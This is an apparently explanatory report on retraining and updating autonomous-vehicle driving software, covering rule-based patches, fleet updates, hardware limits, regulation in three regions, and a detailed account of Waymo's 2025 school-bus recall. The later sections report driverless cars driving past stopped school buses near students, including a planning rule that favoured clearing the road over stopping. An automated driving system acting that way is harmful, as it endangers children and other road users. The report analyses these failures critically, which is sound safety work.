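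If a release changes both perception and planning, engineers can't tell from a rise in hard braking which change is responsible. They can separate the two by replaying the same drives with the new perception model and the old planner. They could also release the changes one at a time, but this takes longer, and cars keep driving with known faults in the meantime.

### Leaving the model alone

Developers can sometimes meet a new requirement without retraining the model. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend adding rule-based safeguards around the model and making other changes to the system. If a detector fails to recognise closed lanes, for example, engineers can add a rule that treats any lane on the city's roadworks list as closed, or set an operating limit that keeps cars off roads with planned closures.

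Engineers can inspect and test such a rule as ordinary software. The perception model behaves as before, so its test results remain valid, and the fleet's earlier miles remain good evidence for driving that the rule does not affect. A rule or limit is therefore an attractive immediate response to a dangerous fault.

The rule works only when something triggers it. A roadworks list does not include a lane that police closed ten minutes ago, and Waymo's narrower limits on closed freeway lanes failed within three days. A rule can also add a new fault to the driving decision, as Uber's one-second delay before hard braking did in Tempe.

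Rules also accumulate. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 40 rules form 780. A rule may also stay in place after the conditions it was written for have changed. Waymo's vehicles, for example, were still requesting confirmation at dark traffic signals after the fleet had grown. Software engineers use the term technical debt for the extra work that such additions create later. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists correction cascades, in which one component compensates for another's errors, as one kind of technical debt found in AI systems.

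Such a correction can become dangerous when engineers retrain the model. Suppose the old model places cyclists 1 metre too close, and a rule adds 1 metre to compensate. If the new model places them correctly, the same rule makes them appear 1 metre farther away than they are, and the car brakes late. The new model would pass tests run on it alone, because the fault appears only when it is combined with the rule. Engineers therefore have to test each retrained model with the existing rules in place, and again without the rules that compensated for the old model's errors.

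## Getting the new model onto vehicles already on the road

After a retrained model passes its checks, who owns the vehicles largely determines how quickly it reaches them and how many of them receive it.

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it knows which release each car is running and can install a new release or take every car off a type of road within days. Its 2025 recall over stopped school buses needed no letters to owners because, according to the filing published by NHTSA, Waymo owned all the affected cars and had already updated them.

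A carmaker that sells its cars has less control over updates. Some cars are out of mobile range, some have computers that cannot run the update, and some owners put it off. Suppose a company sends an urgent fix to 1 million cars, 95% of them can receive it, and 90% of those owners install it within a month. The other 145,000 cars still have the fault. If each drives 1,000 miles a month and the fault causes one crash per 50 million miles, together they will average about three crashes a month until they get the fix.

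Owners can also undo a repair. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars because Autopilot, its Level 2 driver-assistance feature, did too little to keep drivers attentive. A software update added warnings and controls. Crashes continued in updated cars, and in April 2024 NHTSA began to examine whether the update was an adequate remedy. It noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. The recall concerned how the car supervised its driver rather than perception, but the same problem could arise with any repair that a customer can switch off.

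### When the old computer cannot run the new model

A car's computer can do a limited number of operations per second, and the manufacturer sets that limit years before anyone knows what later models will need. If the computer can do 100 trillion operations a second and eight cameras each take 30 pictures a second, it has about 0.4 trillion operations for each picture. A larger model that needs 1 trillion could process only 12 or 13 pictures a second from each camera. At 30 mph, the car would travel about 1.1 metres between processed pictures instead of 0.45, so the model would have fewer pictures in which to detect a pedestrian.

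Engineers can shrink the larger model by storing its parameters less precisely, removing those that have little effect, or distilling it into a smaller network. The smaller model will get some cases wrong that the larger one gets right, so it needs its own regression tests. A company whose cars use three kinds of computer must either test three models for each release or leave older cars with faults it has fixed in newer ones.

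Tesla began installing its Hardware 3 computer in 2019 and in 2023 began switching new cars to Hardware 4, which came with higher-resolution cameras. By early 2025, version 13 of "Full Self-Driving" ran only on Hardware 4, while Hardware 3 cars received a version 12 release. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought the feature.

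For an earlier upgrade in 2021, Tesla charged owners with still older computers $1,000 for Hardware 3 if they wanted to subscribe to the feature. At that price, replacing the computers in a million cars would cost $1 billion, although Tesla's own cost may be different. Replacing the computer also leaves the old cameras in place, and no computer can recover a distant pedestrian's outline that the camera didn't record.

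### New sensors and old evidence

Waymo is changing its sensors as well as its computers. Its fifth-generation system, fitted to Jaguar cars, has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The sixth generation, as Waymo presented it in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The recall for flooded roads that Waymo filed with NHTSA in May 2026 covers both generations, so both were in use by that spring.

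A vehicle with fewer sensors can still perceive as well, because each sensor may be better or better placed. But a model trained on the old cameras' images is used to their height, angle, sharpness and colour, and the new cameras' images differ in all of these. Engineers can resize and recolour old recordings to resemble new ones, but they cannot easily reconstruct what a camera in a different position would have seen behind a parked van.

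Test results carry over even less well. If a developer has shown on 300,000 encounters that the old system misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000, that result applies only to the old sensors and model together. The developer can save some of the work by fitting both sets of sensors to a few cars and recording the same encounters with each. A label that gives a pedestrian's position in the street is valid for both recordings, and engineers can examine the encounters in which only one system detects the person. This compares the two systems efficiently, but a few cars will take a long time to record enough encounters to establish a very low miss rate.

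Most of Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles probably come from fifth-generation cars, so they are weaker evidence about sixth-generation cars. A fault may also affect only one generation. The school-bus recall covers only fifth-generation cars, so it does not show how the newer cars behave around school buses.

### Recalls and recall queries in the United States

A US manufacturer does not need permission to install new driving software. Once it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must file a recall report within five working days, notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. If it has no remedy yet, it files the report first and amends it later, as Waymo had to do over flooded roads.

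NHTSA begins its own investigation of a possible defect with a preliminary evaluation, in which it gathers reports and questions the manufacturer. After a recall, it can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy works and covers enough vehicles. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

This procedure allows very fast repairs, but outsiders may not see the evidence until the work is done. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed on 12 May, covers software versions released before 7 November 2024. Waymo filed it six months after the first release without the defect. For a fleet with frequent updates, a recall can serve mainly as a public record of a repair already made.

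### Europe's rules for updates

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs how manufacturers update vehicle software in the EU and other places that apply it. An authority or its technical service audits the manufacturer's update management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record what each update changes, which vehicles can take it, and whether it affects any function covered by the vehicle's approval. Software relevant to an approval carries an identification number, so an inspector can compare the software on the car with what the authority approved.

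The regulation also sets rules for installation. The vehicle must reject an update that did not come from the manufacturer or that someone has altered. It must have enough power to complete the installation, and if the installation fails, it must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the user what the update is for and prevent driving during the installation if that would be dangerous.

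None of this shows that a retrained model recognises pedestrians better than the old one. Type approval, which the EU requires before sale, covers that question. Under EU Regulation 2018/858, the manufacturer must report any change to the details in its approval file. The authority can then revise the documents if no new tests are needed, extend the approval after further inspections or tests, or require a new approval if the change is too large for an extension.

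Raising an automated system's top speed from 40 to 60 mph clearly changes what the authority approved. A retrained detector is harder to classify because it may behave differently in any scene, even if the system's purpose, speed limit and operational design domain stay the same. The manufacturer first judges whether the change affects the approval, so the approval process depends on honest records and on auditors who understand learned models.

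### China's filing and approval rules

Chinese manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before releasing them. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules in a joint notice. An update that leaves the approved technical parameters unchanged can go ahead after filing, while one that changes them may first require a change to the product's approval. Updates that add automated driving functions need the ministry's approval. If an update repairs a safety defect, the company must also follow the market regulator's recall procedure, so that it cannot quietly fix the defect through a routine update. A mandatory national standard with technical requirements much like those of UN Regulation 156 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

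| Place | Check before the update | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer's own | NHTSA investigations, recalls and recall queries |
| European Union | Audited update process, with new tests if the authority decides the change requires them | Audits, checks on vehicles in use and recalls |
| China | Filing for all updates, approval for those that add automated driving functions | Recall supervision by the market regulator |

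Whether an outside review is worth the delay depends on how often the known fault causes dangerous events. Suppose it causes one a week and a review takes four weeks. Suppose 5% of updates introduce a new fault that causes ten events a week for eight weeks, and the review catches half of these faults. Waiting allows four events and prevents two on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 80), so the company should install the fix at once. If the known fault causes only one event every four weeks, waiting allows one event and still prevents two, so the company should wait. A fleet operator can often avoid this choice by keeping its cars away from conditions that trigger the fault until the review is finished.

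### Waymo's school-bus recall

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign on the left side, is extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the federal investigation, describes an event in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo with nobody at the wheel approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and paused. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA knew of only this event, from a news report, but considered others likely because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

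In its recall filing (25E084), Waymo attributes the behaviour to a rule meant to keep its cars from obstructing public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. The rule had caused no such trouble until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car yielding to a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and made the car drive on to clear the road.

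The car had detected the school bus and had stopped or was stopping for it. By Waymo's account, it misjudged what another vehicle was trying to do and so wrongly decided to proceed. More training pictures of school buses would not have helped, because the software put courtesy to one vehicle ahead of the safety of people crossing the road.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | First release with the fault, widely installed by mid-September |
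| 22 September | First event Waymo later linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers find the cause after an increase in such events |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on a fix outside its normal release cycle |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
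| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

Waymo finished installing the fix 18 days after deciding on it. Cars owned by customers could hardly be updated that quickly. But Waymo filed the recall more than three weeks after the repair, and on 24 November Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, was still asking the company whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it.

On 20 November, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)). In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accuses the company of choosing to keep children in avoidable danger after at least two attempted fixes failed.

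A pause at fixed hours would have been easy to enforce, but it would have put some riders into human-driven cars, whose drivers also pass stopped school buses. A temporary pause near bus routes at those hours would still have been the more cautious choice, because the children had no say in the risk and Waymo could not yet show that its repair worked.

### Whether later cars misread the lights

The remedy made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than moving out of another vehicle's way. If the earlier priorities had been the only fault, the illegal passes should have stopped on 17 November. They continued, and an event two months later points to a different cause.

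On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped correctly and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, but an agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past based on that answer.

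The repaired rule could not have prevented this, because both the car and the agent were deciding whether the signals were on. The agent answered incorrectly. The question also suggests that the car's perception system had not determined whether they were on, although the software may routinely ask for confirmation, as it did at dark traffic lights.

Flashing lights are difficult to detect because a light between flashes looks the same in a single picture as one that is off. Suppose each flash of a strobe lasts 20 milliseconds, and a camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds with a 5-millisecond exposure. The camera will catch about three flashes in four. If the timing varies from flash to flash, it will miss four in a row only about once in 250 times. If the flashes synchronize with the camera, it could miss many more. Different makes of bus also have different lamps and flash patterns,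 so a detector trained on some may do worse on others.

Several other reports are consistent with this kind of problem. Waymo told reporters that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test in early December, and two or three more violations followed. The district's transport director also said that some of the cars had not stopped at all before reaching a bus. A fault that makes a car yield and then move off too soon would not explain this.

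Evidence suggests that the fault in the filing was not the only cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in that city since May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had documented 19 passes by 20 November. Some of the other seven may not have led to a citation by the time Waymo filed, but the rest would need another explanation.

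This evidence makes it likely that trouble reading the lights contributed to some later incidents, but it cannot establish how many. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to explain how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses and when remote staff may tell a car to proceed. NHTSA also requests video of each incident, along with the car's planned path and its predictions for nearby road users. With this information, an investigator could tell whether a car failed to detect the lights, detected them but planned to proceed, or followed bad advice from remote staff.

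### Why most incidents came after the fix

NHTSA opened its recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, whereas the recall covered 3,067. Waymo counted every car that had run the faulty software and stated that all of them had received the fix. The query came a year later and most likely includes only cars still in service, which would explain the difference of 172. RTTNews (2026) gives 2,895 as the number of cars updated in 2025, but this conflicts with Waymo's filing, and RTTNews probably applied the query's figure to the earlier date.

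The number of incidents is harder to establish. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and the agency's public summary lists only eight citations from Austin. By 20 November 2025, the Austin and Atlanta school districts had reported 25 passes between them. If NHTSA's total includes all 25, it must also include at least 26 later incidents for the later ones to be a majority. Public figures from the two cities to the end of January add only eight or nine. Either NHTSA knows of many incidents that have not been made public, or it left some of the early ones out of its count.

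The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the later period was much longer. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks between the wide installation of the faulty release and the end of the repair, and 60 in the 36 school weeks that followed. The later incidents would be 60% of the total, but the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7. But if all 60 had occurred in the 16 school weeks before the end of March, the rate in those weeks would have been 3.8, little better than before, so NHTSA would need the dates of the incidents as well as the total.

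Austin's school district documented 19 passes in about 13 weeks of school up to 20 November, and five more by mid-January. Allowing for holidays, the second period had about five school weeks, in which the old rate would have produced about seven passes. If the cars' behaviour had not changed, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer. These figures therefore neither support nor refute the "material improvement" Waymo claimed that winter.

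Waymo's statement about citations since March is stronger evidence if it is complete. April to early November 2026 included about 20 school weeks, in which Austin's old rate would have produced about 29 passes. Chance could not explain a fall to none. But Waymo installed other releases during the winter, and one of those may have caused the fall. The cars may now behave well even though the recall remedy was inadequate.

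### What would show that the repair worked

The first requirement is to know the violation rate before and after the repair, which means counting encounters as well as violations. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's claim that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. NHTSA has asked how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by the number of encounters would show whether the cars improved or just met fewer buses, for example during the summer holidays.

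Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's further claim that its cars had become better than people around school buses. This claim could be tested with the same figures for human drivers. People often break this law. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more than 7,000 violations by all vehicles. These counts do not give a rate, because nobody has published how often human drivers or Waymo's cars met a stopped bus in Austin.

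The repair also has to be tested on enough encounters. Suppose the fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally passed one in 1,000 of them before the fix. One week without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten school weeks. Those encounters should include the makes of bus, light patterns and angles of approach that caused trouble before. A week of easy encounters on wide, straight roads would provide little evidence about how the car handles a bus that it approaches from a side street.

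Finally, someone other than the operator has to be able to report a failure. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras, and police review the recordings before issuing a citation. In a city without these cameras, Waymo could go months without a citation while still illegally passing school buses. Citations alone give a company little financial reason to hurry, since 24 of them at Austin's $300 fine come to $7,200.

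The operator's own monitoring is still useful. It found the first event that Waymo linked to the fault, which had drawn no citation. Comparing the two sources can also indicate how many violations both have missed. Suppose the bus cameras record 20 violations and the company's monitoring finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The company has found three-quarters of the violations the cameras caught. If it finds the same share of all violations, there were 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so about five are missing from both. The true number will be higher if the same conditions, such as a lorry half hiding the bus, cause both sources to miss violations.
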